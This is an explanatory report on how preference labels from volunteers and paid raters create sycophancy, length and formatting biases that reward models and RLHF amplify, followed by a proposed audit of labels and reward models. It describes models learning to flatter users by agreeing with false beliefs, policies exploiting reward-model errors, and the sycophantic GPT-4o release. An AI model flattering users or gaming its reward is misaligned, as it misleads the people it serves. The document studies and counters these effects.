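$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing response and $y_0$ a correction, each drawn from the base model's responses of that kind. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes correctly, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. Raters who tend to prefer agreement will then usually produce a reward that does too.

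There are exceptions, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth endorses something absurd and wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement still gets 54 per cent of all votes, yet $B$ is about −0.09 and the learned reward is higher for corrections on average.

If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the votes, a positive $B$ guarantees a positive gap only when the reward model's errors are small. With vote shares between 10 and 90 per cent and a $B$ of 0.41, the guarantee holds only if the reward model's predicted shares on mixed pairs are wrong by at most 3.6 percentage points on average.

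Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from people who wrote the prompts will produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the response that repeats it. This matters for voting sites, where volunteers judge answers to their own questions. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. A site could do so by collecting prompts that contain a false belief and showing the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote them and to other volunteers.

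### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons, based on DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), OpenLLaMA (about 3 billion) and Llama (about 7 billion). The prompts came from SycophancyEval, which takes questions from tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and adds a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, with similar results for all three reward models.

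The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The researchers then took a separate model based on Llama 3, sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement. It fell on the other prompts, as the theory predicts. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

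The two sets of 64 responses may differ in tone or length as well as in agreement, because the instructions differed and the researchers didn't control for style. The experiments also start from finished reward models, so they test how a reward changes behaviour but not how particular raters' labels produce the reward.

The theory assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can give each response any score, and a policy that reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty. In practice, reward models learn from limited data, and training stops short of the optimum. A policy can also learn to produce odd responses that the reward model overrates. These differences may make the growth smaller or larger than the formula predicts.

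### Agreement in volunteers' and paid raters' labels

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a preference for agreement in the labels themselves, comparing Arena's votes with the labels in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. A language model scored how far each response agreed with the user and flagged inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a claim that needed correction. In two checks, its judgments matched people's about 92 and 93 per cent of the time.

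The last column below leaves out ties and shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response when the two differed.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable one preferred, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (unpaid) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| HH-RLHF (paid) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (recruited) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

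By this measure, Arena's volunteers and the paid crowdworkers favoured agreement equally, and almost as strongly as the raters in the muscle example. But agreement is often right. When the grader flagged only one of the two responses for inappropriate agreement, raters preferred that response 55 per cent of the time on Arena, 58 per cent in HH-RLHF and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. Preferred responses were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, so the preference for agreement is partly useful.

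A 55/45 preference gives a reward gap of 0.20, and at a strength of 10 the formula turns an even split into 88 per cent for the preferred answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the labels but didn't train a model on them, so their results show a small initial bias but not how large it would become. Their conclusion that the evidence weakens the simple story in which human feedback teaches models to flatter may therefore be too reassuring.

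When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Arena's volunteers favored agreeable responses more than the labelers of the other two datasets did. The preferred response was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 23.4 percentage points on Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the difference was −2.3 points. This fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. However, Arena users who made invalid claims but seemed open to correction slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of volunteering, because the datasets differ in their prompts and models, and HH-RLHF asked its crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests.

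In a related experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge in place of human raters and found that a bias grew during training. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. For each value, they trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one with a judge that emphasised the value and one with a judge that favoured its opposite. The average difference in inappropriate agreement between the copies grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The growth supports the theory, but it was modest even though the researchers had picked values likely to show it.

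### Length and formatting

A preference for longer answers can grow in the same way, and length has no fixed upper limit as a percentage does. Suppose the lengths of the base model's answers are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and raters choose an answer that is 50 words longer 60 per cent of the time. If the reward keeps rising at that rate, each unit of optimisation strength adds about 20 words. The average answer is then 220 words at strength 1, 301 at strength 5 and 403 at strength 10, though few raters compared answers that long.

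The bias in the labels is often small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were consistently but only slightly longer than rejected ones. Volunteers also sometimes prefer the shorter response. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test for reward models from Arena votes in which people rejected a response at least 1.3 times as long as the other and with at least as much formatting.

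In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a collection used to train several popular reward models. When only one response had list-style formatting, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to add structure while keeping the content similar. The preference models they tested favoured the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time.

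The 65.5 and 89.5 per cent figures measure different things, so the rise from one to the other does not by itself show that the reward model enlarged the bias. A reward model that predicted a 60/40 split in favour of the structured version on every pair would score that version higher in 100 per cent of pairs. When paid raters judged the same rewritten pairs, they preferred structure about as often as the reward models did.

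Jargon and vagueness provide better evidence that reward models can favor a feature more than people do. The reward models disagreed with the majority of three raters on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. Across all five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, the features' average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with reward models' choices. A bias can therefore grow while the reward model learns, before policy training starts. Shapira and colleagues' theory leaves this out because it assumes a perfectly fitted reward.

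*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared arena votes with MultiPref and PRISM, both of which used recruited raters. Most traits affected choices similarly in all three, although arena voters didn't seem to favour politeness as the others did. The datasets differed more in the responses being compared. One response had more structured formatting than the other in 71 per cent of arena pairs but only 20 per cent of PRISM pairs, where the topics were more often about values. A reward model trained on arena votes therefore gets many more examples from which to learn a preference about formatting.

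### What limits the growth

A developer can limit the bias by stopping at a lower optimisation strength, but this also weakens everything else the model learns from the reward, including accuracy and clarity.

Training also changes the model less when the base model almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero in that case. The next table keeps the 60/40 preference and varies the starting rate.

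| Base model's rate of agreement | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Best of four samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% | 94% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% | 34% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% | 4% |

A weak push has little effect on a confident model. At strength 10, though, a model that agreed once in a hundred times ends up agreeing more than a third of the time. The only responses that training cannot amplify are those the base model never writes.

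The developer can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from every response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing and correcting responses. In the muscle example, the ratio is $1.5^\beta$, so the penalty is 0.41 at every strength and cancels the reward gap. If training would already reduce agreement, the penalty is zero.

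The penalty keeps agreement at the base model's 50 per cent but doesn't lower it. Every correction keeps its score and every agreeing response loses the same amount, so training still favours a clear correction over a muddled one as strongly as before. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, the policy trained with the penalty is closest to the one ordinary training would produce. They use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

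Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the average rate of agreement steady but lets agreement rise on some prompts. It also requires software that recognises false beliefs and agreement with them, and the policy may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. They didn't test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when the best of several sampled responses was chosen.

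Another correction adds training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response showed a given bias, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it, and trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen response. The models' average rate of disagreement with people's choices fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but the rate rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure, where the models had already matched people's tastes, and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar overcorrection in recent reward models trained to ignore length, some of which preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones.

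Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with increasing penalties for length. The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or word fragments), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, training changed neither figure. Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that the reward model gives confident answers higher scores.

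Length and sycophancy may be connected in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. But in the training experiment, the length penalty didn't significantly change sycophancy.

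### Why weighting raters can't remove a shared bias

If every rater has the same bias, giving some of them more influence doesn't help. Let $p_j$ be the chance that rater $j$ picks the agreeing answer and $w_j$ her weight. The weighted share is

$$\bar p = \frac{\sum_j w_j p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With positive weights, the weighted average lies between the lowest and highest $p_j$. If everyone picks agreement 60 per cent of the time, the result is 60 per cent whatever the weights. If raters range from 55 to 70 per cent, no weighting can bring the result below 55 per cent, and reaching 55 requires giving zero weight to everyone except the least biased.

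Representation weights correct for differences between groups, so they don't remove a bias that all the groups share. Weights based on agreement can make that bias worse. The latent rater models that can discount a minority's preferences also treat a shared bias as the correct answer. If most raters favor flattery, these models give less weight to the few who resist it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that paid raters working under stress may come to prefer emotionally validating answers, which would be another shared bias. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer. This raises the overall share of labels favouring these answers from 50 to 53 per cent and adds 0.12 to the reward gap. At a strength of 10, training would take a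 model that gave such answers half the time to giving them 77 per cent of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain affects preference labels, and volunteers can leave when they are tired. But volunteers may share other influences, such as a stake in the questions they wrote.

A developer can also miss the effects of a shared bias if the same kind of people judge the trained model. Before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

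## Auditing the labels and the trained reward model

A developer can find most of these biases before release by running a fixed series of tests, first on the labels and then on the reward model. The most important test needs people from outside the volunteer pool, because a test set labeled by the same volunteers has the same bias as the training data.

No standard defines which results should stop a release. The limits below are reasonable starting points, but a project should set its own limits before it sees any results.

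| Test | What it detects | Data it needs | Result that should stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Group shares at each step | Filters or weights that distort a group's influence | Optional demographic answers and the excluded labels | One group's exclusion rate is far higher and nobody can explain why |
| 2. Each person's total weight | A few people deciding the result | Lasting identifiers | One person holds more than 1% of the weight |
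| 3. Removal of the busiest 1% | Enthusiasts' tastes | Lasting identifiers | An important preference reverses |
| 4. Removal of the most influential votes | Results too close to call | Votes on shared pairs or models | A result the developer relies on reverses without five votes, or 1% of them if that is more |
| 5. Subjects and values | Gaps in coverage | The text of prompts and answers | Hardly any labels on a subject that users will raise |
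| 6. Anchor pairs over time | Changing standards | Dated votes on unchanged pairs | Standards moved, but training pools ratings from different periods uncorrected |
| 7. Early and late votes in a session | Tiredness or strain | Timestamps, identifiers and shared pairs | The same people's choices shift on a trait that matters |
| 8. Accuracy by group | People whose choices the model predicts badly | Labels from people left out of training | The data can't rule out a gap of more than ten points |
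| 9. Pairs that differ in one trait | Rewards for style, flattery or stereotypes | Rewritten answers and people's votes on them | The model's predicted share is over five points above people's |
| 10. Independent panel | Bias that the volunteers share | Recruited people judging the same pairs | The panel and the model favour opposite answers |

### Whose labels count

The first test has to follow each group through every step. If second-language speakers make up 20 per cent of the attentive volunteers in the earlier example of difficult gold items, filtering cuts their share to 18 per cent. Representation weights then raise it back to 20 per cent, so an auditor who checked only the final shares would miss the drop.

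For the second test, the developer adds up the weights on all of a person's labels. In the raking example, each of the thirty older women had a weight of 11.2 in a pool of 1,000, or 1.1 per cent of the total, so the pool fails the test even when everyone gives the same number of labels. If one of these women gives 200 labels, each with her full weight, and everyone else gives ten, her share rises to 18 per cent. A cap of 20 labels per person reduces it to 2.2 per cent, but only recruiting more older women would solve the problem.

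Removing the busiest people also makes the dataset smaller, so for the third test the developer should also remove the same number of labels at random and compare the results. In the earlier example, ten enthusiasts supplied 22 per cent of the votes, and removing their votes cuts the long answer's share from 54.9 to 45.0 per cent. Removing as many votes at random would nearly always leave the share between 54.4 and 55.4 per cent, so the reversal comes from the enthusiasts' tastes.

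### When a few votes decide the result

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change a ranking of language models. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Choose one model inside the top places and one outside, starting with the closest pair.
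3. Estimate how much each vote, including votes on other models, contributes to the gap between the two scores.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a set limit.
5. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

The last step ensures that every reversal the method finds is real, though the method can miss some. Running it on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

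| Source of votes | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it from second place to first. Less probable results pull harder on Bradley–Terry scores, so upsets like these matter most. A loss that had a 10 per cent chance of happening pulls with a strength of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match.

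Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But it covers only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make its ranking more robust. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball results changed the top team, even though those results don't depend on votes. The sensitivity to removing a few results therefore seems to come largely from close competition at the top, and it doesn't show that a poor model could reach first place.

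The study tested rankings, so the effect of a few votes on a trained reward model is unknown. A developer can still run the same test on the shared pool. If 50 volunteers split 26 to 24, removing three votes from the majority reverses the result, while reversing a 30–20 split requires removing eleven. The developer should call the 26–24 result a tie or collect more votes. The developer should not delete the influential votes, because an upset may be the honest choice of someone with unusual tastes.

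### What the labels are about

A dataset can include the right people and still contain almost nothing on an important subject. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure this. They drew up seven categories of human values from the literature on philosophy and ethics, and five researchers assigned one category to each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, whose raters were paid. In a trial on 200 items, the researchers agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on the hand-labelled items and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of its results and judged 84 per cent correct.

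Of the hand-labelled items, 37 per cent were about seeking practical information, 31 per cent about knowledge for its own sake, and 3 per cent about justice and the rights of people and animals. The classifier was least reliable for empathy and well-being, two of the categories a developer might most want to check.

The method doesn't show which values raters preferred. In HH-RLHF, the classifier put 33.84 per cent of the chosen texts and 33.71 per cent of the rejected ones in the knowledge category, and 1.76 per cent of each in the justice category. One likely reason is that the chosen and rejected texts begin with the same conversation and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, so it may often have stopped before the answers differed. To study preferences, a project should classify only the final answers and compare the two within each pair. The original method is still useful for finding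 thinly covered subjects, where a few volunteers or rigged votes could have a large effect.

### Voters' standards change

Volunteers can become harder to please while the answers stay the same. The best evidence is a study of Arena's log that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026. They compared votes on the same pairs of models over time, using the 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 between models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the researchers conclude that people became pickier. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

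Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, when people cast 92 per cent of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point a month. That share had fallen during 2023, but the early estimates are based on few votes and a small set of models.

The rise could have come from harder prompts, changes to the website or a different crowd of voters. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation.

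| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 points |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Only within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Without the busiest 1% of identifiers | 1.65 |
| Same identifier, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same identifier judging the same pair of models | 2.30 |
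| First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The last three rows show that existing voters became stricter and that later newcomers were stricter from the start than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rise as AI in general improves. Seeing a strong model in one vote didn't make people stricter in the next, which suggests the change was gradual. But the models on the site improved at a nearly steady rate, so the data can't separate their effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. People may also have started reading more carefully rather than expecting more. The log contains no text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical prompts.

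The share of all Arena votes that were "both are bad" barely changed, from 19.4 per cent in May 2023 to 20.6 per cent in August 2024, because the models improved as voters became stricter. An auditor who checked only this overall share would have missed both changes.

Drift of this kind matters most for ratings of a single answer, such as a thumbs up or down. A volunteer who gave an answer a thumbs up in 2023 might give it a thumbs down a year later, so a developer who pools the two years mixes two standards. Choices between answers are safer to pool, at least on the evidence from 2024.

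Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. For each of 18 fixed models, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. The average drift fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, although three models still showed a clear rise and one a clear fall. By the same subtraction, if rejections of a new model rise 8 points, from 12 to 20 per cent, while rejections on the reference pairs rise 7 points, from 15 to 22 per cent, only 1 point of the increase is specific to the new model.

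The reference models still received new prompts, and prompts change over time too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Arena's prompts in Russian grew from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. Anchor pairs are a stricter reference because they fix both the prompt and the answers. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both corrected and raw figures, since people's needs may really have risen.

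### Changes in a rater's state

Raters' judgment may also change within a single session. In July 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed an audit to test their hypothesis that strained raters come to prefer emotionally validating answers. If a dataset includes timestamps and identifiers, auditors would check whether choices shift during a session, or whether many raters shift together after a change in their work.

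Raters who share conditions also supply less independent evidence than their number suggests. If the correlation within a group of $n$ raters is $\rho$, the effective sample size is the total divided by

$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the correlation as an illustration, and nobody has measured it among preference raters.

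The second part of the audit examines a trained model's answers to 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. Software would measure, for example, how early an answer validates the user's feelings, and how often it validates them compared with how often it suggests help. If the hypothesis is right, validation will be concentrated in the answers about distress.

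The September 2026 version of the proposal contains a plan for a pilot but no results. The pilot would use three versions of one open model to check whether the measurements are reliable, but it couldn't show that raters' strain caused any pattern it found. A sensible model should be more comforting about grief than about train times, so the predicted pattern could appear even if strain had no effect.

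A volunteer site could test for tiredness more directly by showing each person randomly chosen pairs from the shared pool near the start and end of a session, then comparing that person's early and late choices. Comparing all early votes with all late votes would mix the effect of tiredness with differences between people who leave quickly and people who stay.

### Accuracy for each group

To test the reward model, the developer should set aside some volunteers and all their labels before training. If a volunteer's labels appear in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by learning her habits. Repeated prompts cause a similar problem, so the test set should also exclude prompts used in training. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of the Arena prompts they had collected in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

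Accuracy is the share of test labels for which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. Suppose a site sets aside 1,000 people with one label each, divided as in the raking example.

| Group | People | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 35 | 600 | 420 | 70% | 66–74% |
| Men 35 and over | 290 | 203 | 70% | 64–75% |
| Women under 35 | 80 | 52 | 65% | 54–75% |
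| Women 35 and over | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42–75% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 693 | 69.3% | 66–72% |

Although the overall figure looks healthy, the model may do no better than a coin toss for older women, or it may serve them as well as anyone. The gap between young men and older women is ten points, with a margin of error of about 18, so the true gap could be anything from 28 points in the men's favour to eight in the women's. With a sample this small, a developer who reported "no significant difference" would not have shown that the model works equally well for both groups.

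The test would need about 260 older women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true ten-point gap. Older women make up 3 per cent of the pool, so finding that many would mean setting aside nearly 8,700 volunteers. Recruiting older women specially for the test would take far fewer people.

Extra labels from the same thirty women reduce the margin of error less than the usual formula implies. With ten labels each, that formula gives a margin of 5.5 points, but if the results for each woman's labels have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for shared conditions gives 7.6. Even that margin may be too small, since thirty volunteers can all be unusual in the same way.

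A real gap in accuracy between groups can come from disagreement within a group rather than from a reward model that neglects it. If members of one group split 60/40 on every pair, a model given only the prompt and answers can't exceed 60 per cent accuracy for them. For a group that splits 80/20, the limit is 80 per cent. The developer should therefore also compare the model's predicted vote shares with each group's actual shares.

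### Pairs that differ in one trait

In the ninth test, the developer rewrites an answer to add one trait, keeps the content as similar as possible and compares the scores of the two versions. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness (broad statements that touch on many points without saying anything specific). A volunteer project should also test any style its enthusiasts seem to like.

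People have to judge the same pairs as the reward model, and the comparison should use the model's predicted probabilities, not how often it scores one version higher. If 60 per cent of people prefer the list version, a prediction of 75 per cent would mean training had enlarged the preference.

An audit can also vary the group a person belongs to. Elle tested seven reward models on questions from BBQ, a benchmark for stereotypes. One question is who probably planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the bombing. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Elle found stereotyped patterns, but they differed between models, so a developer can't rely on tests of somebody else's model.

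A developer can also estimate how much optimisation would amplify a trait. They sample up to 32 answers from the language model, let the reward model choose the best, and measure how the chosen answers change as the number of samples grows. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used this method to measure correctness in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and found that, on programming problems, many reward models chose worse answers when they had more to choose from. A developer can measure flattery or length in the same way before paying for a full training run.

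### Why the same volunteers can't reveal their shared bias

Suppose 60 per cent of volunteers prefer long answers but only 45 per cent of the target population does. The next table compares a reward model that always scores the long answer higher with one that always scores the short answer higher.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out volunteers | Accuracy on the target population |
|---|---|---|
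| Favours long answers | 60% | 45% |
| Favours short answers | 40% | 55% |

The worse of the two models scores higher on the volunteers' test set. A larger test set of the same kind would not correct this error and would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

The human-preference part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark contains 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people, covering 20 language models and more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues describe the combined votes as an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference, but combining votes can't remove a taste that Arena's voters share.

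The researchers validated the benchmark with data from the same source. They used nine reward models to train nine versions of one Llama model, mostly on Arena prompts, and then collected 12,190 Arena votes on the results. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.77 with the models' final Arena ratings, but with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the benchmark predicts what Arena's voters like. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, the benchmark's human-preference part predicted them slightly less well, while its tests of factual correctness predicted them as well as before. This weakly suggests that the voters' shared taste in style contributed to the result.

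Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere and have entered models on Arena, demonstrated the risk more directly. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. On a test made from Arena prompts and judged by GPT-4o, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 66.5 to 64.4 and then 65.9 per cent. The results show that a model can improve this much on a site's own test without any wider gain. They don't measure bias in a reward model, because the experiment trained language models directly, and each mixture was run only once.

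An independent panel solves much of this problem. Petrova and colleagues' study offers a template for recruiting one. It had 22 demographic groups, with between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each, and used weights from census data. If each comparison came from a different person, that many would be enough to measure a group's preference to within about 2.3 percentage points. Participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes, so 1,000 sessions would cost about £2,250 before the recruitment site's fees.

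For an audit, the panel should judge a fixed set of pairs that the volunteers have also judged, rather than choose its own subjects. The developer can then compare three figures for each trait.

| Volunteers preferring the trait | Reward model's prediction | Panel | Likely source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | Who volunteered |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | Training of the reward model |
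| 60% | 60% | 60% | None so far, though policy training may still enlarge the preference |

Paid panels have their own biases, because people choose to join recruitment sites too, so agreement between the panel and the volunteers is reassuring but not conclusive. The panel also needs prompts that raise safety questions if the developer wants to learn what people think about safety. In Petrova and colleagues' study, 65 per cent of judgments about trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10 per cent of overall judgments.

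### What to publish, and what to keep private

A project should publish how it recruited volunteers, the collection dates and the exact questions on the voting page. For each group, it should give the number of people and labels before and after every step, the exclusion rate and the final weight. It should also report the effective sample size, the share of weight held by the busiest 1 per cent of volunteers, the results on anchor pairs and a confidence interval for every test. If a group was too small to test, the project should state that instead of listing the group as passed.

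Releasing the labels lets outsiders find what the project missed. Chen and colleagues could measure drift because Arena's operators had published a dated log of votes. The log also included voter identifiers, which let them check whether the same voters had become stricter. Termignon and colleagues release all the data that compar:IA collects, but without lasting identifiers or demographic answers, so nobody can use it to repeat most of the group tests.

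Identifiers also put volunteers at risk. One prompt may mention an employer, another a rare illness and a third a home town, and a shared identifier links them to one person. Arena's log avoided much of this danger by leaving out the text. Its identifiers were hashed network addresses, which are addresses that a formula has turned into codes. Hashing alone is weak protection because the older kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values. If the formula is known and uses no secret key, a computer can hash every possible address and match the results to the codes. A random identifier unconnected to the address is safer.

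Frick and colleagues used software to remove samples containing personal information before they released their benchmark. Software like this can miss indirect clues to someone's identity, such as a detailed description of a dispute at work. Demographic answers can also identify a volunteer, since a combination of age, region, education and first language may fit only one person. Sana and colleagues used only de-identified rater numbers and public aggregate statistics, and they recommend strong governance for this kind of work.

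Small groups are hard to audit, and their sizes are hard to conceal. If a project withholds the number of women aged 35 or over but reports 110 women in total and 80 under 35, anyone can work out that the missing number is 30. The project should combine small categories until every published cell has at least ten people, and check that the totals don't reveal any withheld cells. It can publish votes with random identifiers, release prompts in a separate file without identifiers, and let outside auditors examine the linked records on a secure computer under a confidentiality agreement.
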